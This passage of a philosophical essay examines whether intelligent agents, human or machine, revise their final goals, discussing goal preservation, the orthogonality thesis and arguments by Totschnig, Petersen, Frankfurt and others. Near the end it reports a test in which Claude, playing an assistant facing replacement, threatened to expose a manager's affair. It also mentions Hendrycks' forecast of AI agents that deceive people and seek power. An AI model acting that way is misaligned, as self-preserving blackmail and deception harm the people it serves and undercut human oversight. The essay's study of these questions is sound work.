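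A couple who want to love each other again are harder to fit into the goal preservation argument. If they want this for their children's sake, or because they miss being happy, loving each other again would be a means to something they already want. If each wants to care about the other again because the other deserves it, they want to regain a final goal that has weakened or disappeared.

### Choosing a life that will change what one values

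Gandhi knows what the pill will do to him, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices where people do not know what the choice will do to them. Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach a person something she could not have learned without having them. Others change what she cares about most. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul argues that having a child often does too.

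In decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, $\sum_i p_i u(o_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ and $u(o_i)$ is how much she values it. Someone thinking of having her first child can find out how likely the baby is to sleep badly, but Paul argues that she cannot know how much she will value life as that child's parent, and that having the child may change her utility function $u$.

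Suppose a woman now values a life without children at 8 and parenthood at 5, but would value parenthood at 10 once she had a child. If she judges by her present values, as Gandhi does, she will remain childless. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that people should also give weight to the values of their later selves. If she gives her later self a weight of $w$, parenthood is worth $5(1-w) + 10w$, which is more than 8 when $w$ is greater than 0.6. But a person who gave her later selves enough weight could also accept a pill that made her enjoy cruelty, so she needs a reason to trust one later self's judgement more than another's.

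Asking people who have already changed does not fully solve the problem. The vampires in Paul's story all say they love being vampires, but becoming vampires may have given them the values by which they judge it. Similarly, in a 2021 YouGov poll, only 8% of British parents said they regretted having children. This can help someone predict whether she would be content as a parent, but it does not show whether her present reasons for remaining childless are mistaken. Paul suggests that a person can choose to have a child in order to discover what her new life and new preferences will be like.

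Choosing to become a parent departs from goal preservation only if the person is willing to let their most important values change without knowing what they will become. Many parents wanted children long before they had them, so they were pursuing a goal they already held. But people who had no such wish, and chose parenthood out of curiosity about who they would become, do not behave like the hypothetical paperclip-making AI that protects its goal from change.

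### Wanting to want something else

People can seek religious conversion to satisfy a desire they already have, though it can look like the clearest case of seeking new goals. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to act as believers did, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. He had first argued that they should want faith because it might bring them infinite happiness. An unbeliever who followed his advice for that reason would be changing their beliefs to get something they already wanted.

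In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls praying as a young man, "Grant me chastity and continence, but not yet", and being afraid that God would answer too soon. He thought he should lose his lust but did not want to. This is close to what a person with conflicting goals would do if each goal led him to resist losing it. It also suggests that the 15 men who asked for a second injection of degarelix may have been more settled in their judgement than Augustine was when he prayed.

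A wish to lose a desire can also come from other people's disapproval. In 2003 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer reported on interviews with 200 people, most of them very religious, who said that therapy had at least partly changed their homosexual orientation. He apologised for the study in 2012 because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true. Many gay people who tried to change their orientation through such therapy later concluded that nothing had been wrong with them. They had tried to give up love and companionship because they accepted the judgement of their church or family, and they were glad when they failed. Häggström's diagnosis of confusion fits them fairly well, since their community had misled them about which of their wants they would stand by.

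Other people who want to care about something new are hard to call confused, because they know quite clearly what they lack. A father who feels nothing for his newborn son might ask a doctor for help and be offered two pills, one that would make him love the boy and another that would only stop him from feeling bad about not loving him. The second would be enough if he wanted only relief, so choosing the first would show that he wants to love his son, much as Callard's music student wants to love symphonies. Even if he wanted this in order to be a good parent, the love would become a final goal, as her patients' recovery did for Schmidtz's medical student, and he would have it because he thought it worth having.

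## Must an autonomous agent be able to revise its own goals?

A father who takes a pill so that he will love his son chooses one of his own final goals. If the pill works, he will probably lose the power to choose differently, since few parents could stop loving a child by deciding to. It is hard to say whether this would make him more or less autonomous. The same problem comes up with machines, because some philosophers think that an agent with a goal it can never change is not really autonomous, and that a machine as intelligent as people would have to be autonomous.

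Anyone who expects this to protect people from a paperclip maker needs three claims:

- An autonomous agent must be able to revise its goals.
- A generally intelligent agent must be autonomous.
- An agent that can revise its goals will tend to become moral.

Without the claim about morality, an intelligent machine might give up paperclips for something just as bad for people.

### What engineers and Kant mean by autonomy

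Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can act without human guidance. A self-driving car finds its own way through unpredictable traffic, but it doesn't choose whether to take its passenger to the airport. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig finds this notion of autonomy "oddly weak". Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's idea of an agent that gives itself the law, which is what the Greek roots of "autonomy" suggest. Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous if it can decide for itself what its goal or principle will be. A courier who plans her own route is autonomous in the engineers' sense. To be fully autonomous, she must also be able to ask whether delivering parcels is worth doing, and perhaps devote herself to knowledge or justice instead.

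Kant's own idea of autonomy was stricter. He thought reason gives every rational agent the same moral law, so an autonomous person binds herself to that law rather than to any principle she likes. Someone who says general intelligence requires Kant's kind of autonomy has therefore assumed that a general intelligence will recognise morality. Totschnig's looser sense of autonomy leaves open whether it will.

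### Why a final goal might stay final

Totschnig calls the goal preservation argument the "finality argument". He says it assumes that a rational agent needs a well-defined final goal, because without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. Its defenders fear that a machine built to make paperclips would never stop, and they hope that a machine built to serve humanity would do so forever, without tiring or doubting.

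People look like an obvious counterexample to the argument that an agent will not revise its final goals. A woman may abandon a political cause after many years and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are too messy to have a truly final goal. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably right about some people some of the time, so he does not rest his case on human examples.

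Totschnig is similarly cautious about the objection that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. A person who wanted to turn the universe into office supplies would seem mad, but Bostrom answers that a very different mind might regard what people dismiss as obstinacy as consistency, and value it. Totschnig accepts that we should not assume that machines will resemble us, but points out that our own intelligence is the only example we have, so it is hard to tell which of its features are general and which are only human.

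He supports the objection by quoting the physicist Max Tegmark, who sees hints that more intelligent agents change their goals more readily in response to experience. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark suggests that a better understanding of reality may show old goals "to be misguided, meaningless or even undefined". The surveys of American adults described earlier don't clearly support the idea that more intelligent people change their goals more readily, but they measured opinions rather than final goals. Tegmark's suggestion that a goal can turn out to be undefined does not depend on how often this happens to people.

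### Does learning change what a goal means?

Totschnig thinks the decisive objection is that an agent's goal depends on its beliefs. Today's machines seem to be counterexamples, because a programmer could tell a self-driving car to knock over every stop sign in town without changing what it knows. But an agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows about the world, so it may come to understand the goal differently as it learns more.

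Totschnig takes his main example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) what a superintelligent paperclip maker would count as a paperclip. It would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long and clips in a computer simulation. It would also have to decide whether ordinary-looking paperclips still count once it has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, to make more of them. If a paperclip has to be usable, the machine has a reason to stop long before that point.

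Petersen allows that a programmer might avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy, shape and range of sizes. Totschnig doubts that even this would fix the meaning permanently. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so a goal stated in metres depends on a theory about light, space and time. Tegmark says a truly well-defined goal would have to specify the arrangement of every particle in the universe, and Totschnig replies that "particle" and "position" depend on theories too.

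People can discover that a goal of theirs depends on something that does not exist. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had devoted his life to isolating phlogiston, the substance that many of his colleagues believed escaped from burning things. He could not have carried on once he accepted that there was no such substance. He might have studied oxygen instead or given up chemistry, and his old goal would not have determined which. Totschnig compares the choice to the debate over whether to read a political constitution as its authors understood it or as they would have understood it had they known what we know.

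However, a machine can wonder whether an unusable paperclip counts without questioning whether paperclips are worth making. It is like the father trying to work out what being a good father requires. Defenders of the finality argument can say that its goal has not changed. Totschnig answers that an agent that decides what its goal means is in practice deciding what the goal is. This is a good warning to anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence by wording its instructions carefully. It should not reassure people who fear one, because a machine that decided paperclips must be usable might preserve only the people and paper needed to use them.

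### Does a final goal need a justification?

Totschnig also makes an argument he considers incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and so would adopt only a goal that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, an agent's reason, its evolution or its own will, but Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal in every case. This is least convincing if values come from the will, because an agent that found no standard outside itself could affirm a goal such as making paperclips as easily as give it up.

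Parental love also does not seem to need the support of a higher value. Frankfurt (2005) argued in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that love "is not a conclusion". On his account, children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and some parents love children in whom they can see no particular merit. He held that this love does not usually come from judging the children to be exceptionally valuable. A mother who becomes convinced that nothing has objective value will not normally conclude that her daughter's health no longer matters.

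Other human goals do depend on beliefs. A priest who loses his faith may leave the Church, because he served it for the sake of a God he no longer believes in. Totschnig's argument applies to goals like the priest's. To show that every general intelligence would abandon an arbitrary goal, Totschnig would also have to show that no general intelligence could want something without asking for a reason, as a mother wants her child to be well.

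### A fixed goal with room to choose

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis doubts that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. She imagines a machine whose final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until it judges that the world has enough, then turns to making something more useful. Many people would call this machine fully autonomous, although its final goal never changes. Totschnig would presumably say that it has only changed its means. But the same is true of a nurse who moves from a hospital to a hospice because she always wants to relieve suffering, and few people would deny that she is autonomous.

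Dennis also thinks that machines may change their final goals without being able to justify the change. Even an agent that would never knowingly alter its goal might do so by accident, through an action it expected to be harmless. It cannot predict perfectly, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. An agent might even change its goal deliberately if it used a different method of choosing, such as settling for an action that is good enough or preferring a small safe gain to a large risky one.

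Human goals can also change by accident. Some patients who took semaglutide to lose weight found that they had also lost interest in alcohol, though they had not judged their drinking and given themselves a new law. If an agent's goals can change by accident, then observing a change in them does not show that the agent is autonomous in Totschnig's sense.

### Does an agent break a rule by dropping a goal?

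Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against the goal preservation argument itself. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Defenders of the argument can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the argument to hold for agents with almost any ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop a goal without breaking any rule of means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

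Southan has defended the claim in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, where a reader brings up the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Whether she has failed depends on how we count failures:

| What Ronya does on Monday | Failures by Monday's goal | Failures to meet a goal she has at the time |
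|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Abandons the goal | 1 | 0 |

Under the goal preservation argument, Ronya fails if she does not meet the goal she had on Monday, even if she has since given it up. Southan and colleagues count it as a failure only if the agent still has the goal when she fails to meet it, so by their standard Ronya has not failed.

A critic in the same discussion replies with a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality does not forbid people from setting themselves up to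 fail at a goal they will no longer have.

The disagreement is partly about what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes one view, on which a person is incoherent if she has an end, believes that some means is necessary for it and does not intend to take that means. She can meet the requirement by intending the means, changing her belief or dropping the end. Critics object that these three options do not seem equally rational.

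Southan argues only that dropping a goal need not be irrational. Keeping a goal can still be rational, since doing so usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. If Southan is right, there is one less reason to expect machines to keep their goals, but no added reason to expect them to revise those goals.

Most people would still say that a woman who resolves to quit smoking and abandons the resolution at a party has made a mistake. Southan can explain this by the woman's well-being, because smoking will harm her whatever her present goals are. An AI might have no well-being, and then it would lack this separate reason for keeping a goal.

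The critic is more convincing when an agent cares about the outcome. Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from simply wanting it. A man may want to flick a crumb off a table and not mind if the wish disappears. If he cares about something, he also wants to go on wanting it, and may try to revive the desire when it fades. He makes no mistake in dropping the wish to flick the crumb, but a father who knowingly let himself stop caring about his son would fail the boy by doing so. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader suggested that AIs may care about their goals as Gandhi cared about not killing. Southan found this plausible, but replied that it relies on an assumption about what AIs will be like, whereas the argument for goal preservation was supposed to cover any rational agent.

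### The parent and the addict

A mother who cannot help loving her son and an addict who cannot help craving heroin are both unable to end the desire by deciding to. Frankfurt thinks they differ in whether they want to have it. An unwilling addict gives in only because the craving forces him to, and its power over him is "external, and merely coercive". The mother cannot bring herself to abandon her son, but she does not experience this as defeat, because she wholeheartedly wants to love him. If offered a pill to remove the desire, the addict would take it and the mother would refuse.

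On Frankfurt's view, a goal that a person neither can nor wants to revise may be one of the things that make her life her own. He argues that someone who cared about nothing could not decide what to care about, because she would have no way to tell which considerations mattered. He also argues that if a person could drop any concern at will, her choices would be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and argues that people can come to care about things autonomously while being free to do otherwise.

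The willing addict is a harder case for Frankfurt, because the addict too approves of a desire he cannot get rid of. It would not help Frankfurt to say that the drug produced this approval, because he holds that the origin of a desire does not settle whether a person has made it his own. He thinks, for example, that natural selection probably gave people their love of life. The philosopher Alexander Jech argues that Frankfurt's attempt to base practical reason on caring undermines his distinction between desires people identify with and desires they disown.

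The mother still differs from the willing addict in that she has to keep learning what is good for her son, because love, as Frankfurt defines it, is concern for the good of what one loves. If she finds out that he dreads the school she chose, she may move him. She cannot stop loving him, but love leads her to revise much of what she wants for him. The addict may learn better ways to get heroin, but he isn't trying to find out what would be good for the heroin.

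Frankfurt makes the simplifying assumption that people who love are never ambivalent. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that his theory cannot account for people who betray what they love, such as a man who drinks when he should be keeping well for his daughter's party. Frankfurt also grants that love "comes and it goes" and that people can correct it. Someone who loves both worldly success and peace of mind may learn that one tends to spoil the other, and find out which she loves more. People's deepest goals can therefore change over time, although nobody can change them just by deciding to.

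By Frankfurt's standard, a machine that could not stop wanting paperclips, and did not want to stop, might be as autonomous as the mother. He would probably call its goal insane, as he does the preference of Hume's man who would rather destroy the world than scratch his finger. But he thinks such a man has made no error that an argument could correct. Kant would say that neither the machine nor the mother is autonomous in acting from such a desire, because he thought an agent moved by inclination, even affection, takes its law from outside its own reason. So autonomy requires revisable goals by Totschnig's definition but not by Frankfurt's. We cannot learn whether a particular machine would change its goal by choosing between the definitions.

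### Is autonomy part of general intelligence?

Frankfurt separates intelligence from rationality. He says an insect that keeps dodging a hand behaves intelligently but does not deliberate. To make a decision, a creature has to be able to step back from its desires and accept or reject them. An agent that could do everything people do would presumably need this ability, which supports Müller and Cannon's view that general intelligence includes reflection on goals. But such an agent might approve of its desires every time it reflected on them.

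A person can also be highly intelligent and unable to control a powerful desire. The American surgeon William Halsted became addicted to cocaine in the 1880s while testing it as an anaesthetic. He was treated in hospital but still depended on morphine for much of his later life. In those years he developed new operations at Johns Hopkins Hospital and trained some of the country's leading surgeons. If he thought he should stop but was unable to, he lacked autonomy over that part of his life without being any less able to think about medicine.

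Totschnig contrasts a general AI with a self-driving car, which can learn only about road traffic and so can never doubt its goal. He is right that a general intelligence could at least consider such doubts. Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, but adds that failing to imagine one does not prove that none can exist.

### Would revised goals be moral ones?

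Totschnig does not promise that a fully autonomous AI would be good. He describes his conclusion as both good and bad news, since people need not fear an AI fixed on making paperclips but cannot hope to keep a superintelligence under their control. The good news is limited, because an AI that gave up paperclips might still adopt another goal that left no room for people.

Petersen offers an argument that its new goals would tend to be ethical:

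1. A complex final goal has too many details for programmers to specify in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.
2. It does this by looking for the most coherent combination of beliefs and goals. Coherence is a formal standard, which Petersen hopes will avoid the regress that arises when an agent judges one goal by another.
3. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Software can copy and alter itself so easily that the line between a future self and a descendant is blurred.
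4. The machine therefore sees itself as continuing the projects of those who came before it, including its designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use.
5. It finds no sharp line between its designers' goals and everyone else's, so it tries to make all of them cohere, and Petersen thinks that this amounts to ethical reasoning.

Petersen illustrates incoherence over time with Hortense, a character borrowed from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so she books an operation without proper anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. The man who hands over his bank card before a weekend of temptation is a milder case.

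However, internal coherence does not reliably lead people to care about others. A woman who inherits her grandfather's newspaper may know exactly why he founded it, but not share his purpose and sell it to a property developer. Her plans can still be coherent. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who coherently wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

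Petersen also mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and company over money, and whom readers judge better for it. Some real people change their goals as Scrooge does, but others change in the opposite direction, as when a generous man grows bitter and decides that kindness is foolish. Frankfurt thinks reasoning may be unable to settle such differences. If two people fully understand themselves and the facts and still love incompatible things, they may have no choice but "to separate or to slug it out".

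Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, which he thinks is higher than Bostrom would allow.

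## How much can one evolved species show about general intelligence?

Priests, heroin addicts, abolitionists and SS officers have pursued very different goals, but they all belong to one species with one evolutionary history. Müller and Cannon reason from what people do to what a far more intelligent agent could do. Whether this inference works depends on how strong a conclusion they draw.

### Can, must and probably will

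Someone who has watched people revise their goals might conclude any of these things:

- General intelligence can go with goal revision.
- General intelligence must go with goal revision.
- The next general intelligence, such as a very capable machine, will probably revise its goals.

One clear case of a person revising their own goals shows that general intelligence and goal revision can go together, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept this. Bostrom lists situations in which an intelligent agent would deliberately change its final goals. Other agents might refuse to deal with it unless they could trust its promises, so it might make promise-keeping a final goal and let them verify the change. An agent short of memory might delete a part of a complicated goal that would rarely affect its decisions. People can't let others inspect their goals directly or delete a goal to save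 memory, so software might change its goals more easily than people do.

No number of human cases can establish that general intelligence must come with goal revision, because humans share traits that general intelligence presumably does not require, such as having a liver.

A single person could refute the claim that every general intelligence examines its own goals. For example, a farmer would refute it if he had spent fifty years enlarging the family farm and never asked whether it was worth doing. He would not refute the weaker claim that every general intelligence is able to examine its goals, since he might have asked the question if a drought had ruined him. Intelligent fanatics who never question their cause don't refute the weaker claim either, for the same reason. Refuting it would take a generally intelligent person who could not consider whether a goal was worth having, and an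 observer can rarely tell such a person from someone who could but never has.

The claim that a general intelligence can question its goals is therefore hard to refute. But it is little reassurance about an AI built to make paperclips, because an AI that could question that goal but never did would make just as many paperclips as one that couldn't.

A forecast of what the next intelligence will probably do also depends on which minds it covers. Bostrom's thesis concerns all possible minds, most of which nobody will ever build. People worried about extinction need to know about the few that companies are likely to build, and these might resemble human beings either more or less closely than a typical possible mind does.

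### The space of possible minds

Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we are used to comparing people with other people. Someone looking at their brains side by side might not know which was whose, and would see the same layers and types of neuron under a microscope.

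Bostrom expects even an alien to be more like us than a machine might be. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury, predators and its young, and if it lived in groups it might resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, apparently because the artist assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive.

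Human beings are a single evolved species, which is a good reason to doubt that a trait is general just because all people share it. But this doesn't show that any particular trait is peculiar to people. Human beings can count, for example, and any mind that runs a factory will probably have to count too. Müller and Cannon need a similar argument about reflection, and they argue that an agent able to decide what is relevant to its task could also ask whether the task matters. If that argument is sound, it would apply to machines even if no human being had ever changed a goal, and if it is flawed, human examples cannot fix it.

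Comparisons among humans have a similar limit. If researchers found that more intelligent people revised their final goals more often, they would learn something about how extra intelligence affects human minds. They would learn very little about how it affects other kinds of minds, because their subjects would all have much the same kind of brain.

### Are people too messy to count?

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom set the human case aside for a more specific reason, which Totschnig reconstructs before criticising. Natural selection assembled the human mind piecemeal and culture added its own influences, leaving a jumble of instincts and social pressures that dominate at different times. On this view, the woman who gave up a political cause for her family never had a well-defined final goal, and a different instinct or pressure became dominant. Engineers, the argument goes, can give a machine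 one clear goal from the start.

Yudkowsky (2001) writes in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a mind's final goals need not change when its instrumental goals do, and that anyone who wanted them to might have to design the mind that way deliberately. He writes that human beings choose their actions through a vast system of instincts, emotions, intuitions, pleasure and pain.

If people have no final goals, they are a poor test of the goal preservation argument, which is about agents that do. But then the theory, which is meant to predict how future general intelligences will behave, doesn't fit the only one anyone has studied. Häggström counted this among the theory's weak points in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some humility about predictions based on the theory. The mismatch could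 mean that human beings are defective examples of intelligent agents, or that the theory describes an idealized kind of agent that may never exist.

A defender could reply that a mind with inconsistent preferences would make them consistent if it were intelligent enough. Suppose Tom prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap his drink for one he prefers. A trader can sell him three swaps in a row, after which he has the drink he started with and is three pence poorer. Omohundro expects a machine to notice such weaknesses and remove them by rewriting its goals as a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every outcome.

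In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong and two colleagues doubt that an agent with mixed goals would be under strong pressure to combine them into one consistent formula. People fall for extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. The agent might also think the change too dangerous, because the new formula could permanently leave out something it values. A machine that started with mixed goals could therefore have good reasons to keep them mixed, which would make it more like a person than the messy-mind reply assumes.

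Armstrong and his colleagues also treated people who show no interest in power or self-improvement as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's predictions about machines. One reader answered that such people may be choosing sensibly, because life is short, study is slow and mental abilities fade by middle age. A machine would face none of these limits, so it might seek to improve itself even if it had the same goals as those people. This convincingly explains the lack of interest in self-improvement, but it does less to explain why some people turn down power they could easily have had.

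### Is the mess part of being intelligent?

Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks the inconsistency of human motives is useful. He argues that evolution gave animals many "vicarious selectors", internal checks that rule out a bad action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. People have many of these checks, from pain to a sense of fairness. The checks often disagree, and people have no single scale for weighing them. A hungry man eats without restraint and remembers his diet when he is less hungry. Heylighen calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature", because an urge that a person overrides today may be the one they need when circumstances change. He describes conscious reflection as a kind of discussion among these competing values, through which people choose goals for themselves.

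He also argues that no intelligence could manage without values to tell it what to attend to. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, far too many to check. Life outside chess has no limit on what might happen next. An agent that judged every possible step by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish thinking.

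This is a strong argument against an agent that calculates everything, but an agent with one goal may be able to avoid the problem by using shortcuts, as AlphaZero does in chess. AlphaZero cannot check every sequence of moves, so it learned to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and it uses the estimate to decide which moves to examine. All its shortcuts serve the one goal of winning. Heylighen replies that shortcuts for chess do not carry over to other problems. That is true, but a doctor uses hundreds of rules of thumb in very varied situations, all for the sake of her patients' recovery. The fact that an intelligent agent needs many rules of thumb does not imply that it must want many things for their own sake.

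Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis, but his view supports Müller and Cannon less than that suggests. He traces the ability to choose one's own goals to being alive, since a living body must find food and repair itself or die. Large language models have no such need. He says they have "acquired preferences" learned from human writing and take their goals from their users. A language model could then be highly intelligent and have no goals of its own to revise. On this account, people reflect on their goals partly because they are organisms, so their reflection is weak evidence about nonliving systems.

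Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, gives a different reason why people may be special. A fish looks only a short way ahead and usually survives that long. People can foresee their own deaths, so they know that their most basic goal, survival, will fail, and they may come to put other goals ahead of it. Intelligence contributes to this change by providing foresight, but the change also requires a body that will die, and Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself might not care much whether any one copy survived.

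### Evolved minds and domesticated ones

In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry points out that until recently every goal-directed agent we knew was a product of natural selection. He argues that evolution also built people to resist anyone who tries to override their goals, and that a cult leader who succeeds is an exception. If so, human stubbornness and human flexibility are equally suspect as evidence about general intelligence. Someone who discounts the repentant slave trader because evolution made people changeable should also discount the lifelong fanatic, whose refusal to change may be a product of evolution too.

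The human case would be more relevant if natural selection shaped machines too. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will, because selection works on anything that varies and competes. He expects companies and armies to keep the AI agents that do best against their rivals, and he expects those agents to deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine* that the selection of AI agents looks more like domestication, in which breeders with foresight choose animals for docility.

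If Boudry and Friederich are right, the minds that companies build may differ from ours at least as much as a sheepdog's temperament differs from a wolf's. Hendrycks argues that machines may come to share some human drives, but he expects those to be selfishness and a desire for power. Neither account gives a reason to expect selection to produce machines that question their goals.

### An example with invented numbers

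Bayes' theorem offers a way to work out how much the human case should change someone's mind. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that intelligence itself brings goal revision, and $D$ the hypothesis that revision depends on a mind's design. Let $E$ be the fact that human beings sometimes revise their goals. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid D)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(D)}$$

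The numbers here are invented. Suppose Maria begins by thinking $R$ and $D$ equally likely. If $R$ is true, she thinks an intelligent species like ours has a 95% chance of revising its goals. If $D$ is true, she thinks only 20% of possible designs would lead to revision, and that a machine very unlike us has the same chance of revising its goals. Before considering human beings, she therefore gives such a machine a 57.5% chance of revising its goals.

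She still has to decide how likely human revision was if $D$ is true. If she treats people as a random draw from all designs, the probability is 20%. But if social animals with many competing urges are especially likely to revise their goals, it might be 80%.

| $P(E \mid D)$ | Maria's probability for $R$ after considering people | Chance that the machine revises its goals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 82% |
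| 80% | 54% | 61% |

In the lower row, the human evidence raises her forecast for the machine by less than four percentage points. Anyone who attributes human flexibility to a messy evolutionary history should choose something like this row. Another reason to choose it is that only a species able to think about its goals could hold this debate, so the people weighing the evidence were bound to find at least one such species, whichever hypothesis is true.

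Maria would gain little by studying more people. Once she knows that some human beings revise their goals, under either hypothesis she would expect the same of others with the same kind of brain. She would learn far more from an independent case, just as biologists learned more about eyes by finding that octopuses and vertebrates had evolved similar ones separately. Suppose she starts with the lower row's 54% probability for $R$ and then meets a second general intelligence of a very different design. Her probability rises to 85% if it revises its goals and falls to about 7% if it never does.

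A language model would not be an independent second case, because it learns from human writing. Boudry describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an assistant whom a manager planned to replace, threatened to reveal the manager's affair. He thinks the model was continuing a story as scheming people in its training texts would. If a model produced a statement that it had reconsidered its purpose, it might likewise be repeating what people write about themselves, and it would then be little more evidence than another human being. A machine that had become generally intelligent without learning from human writing would be much better evidence.
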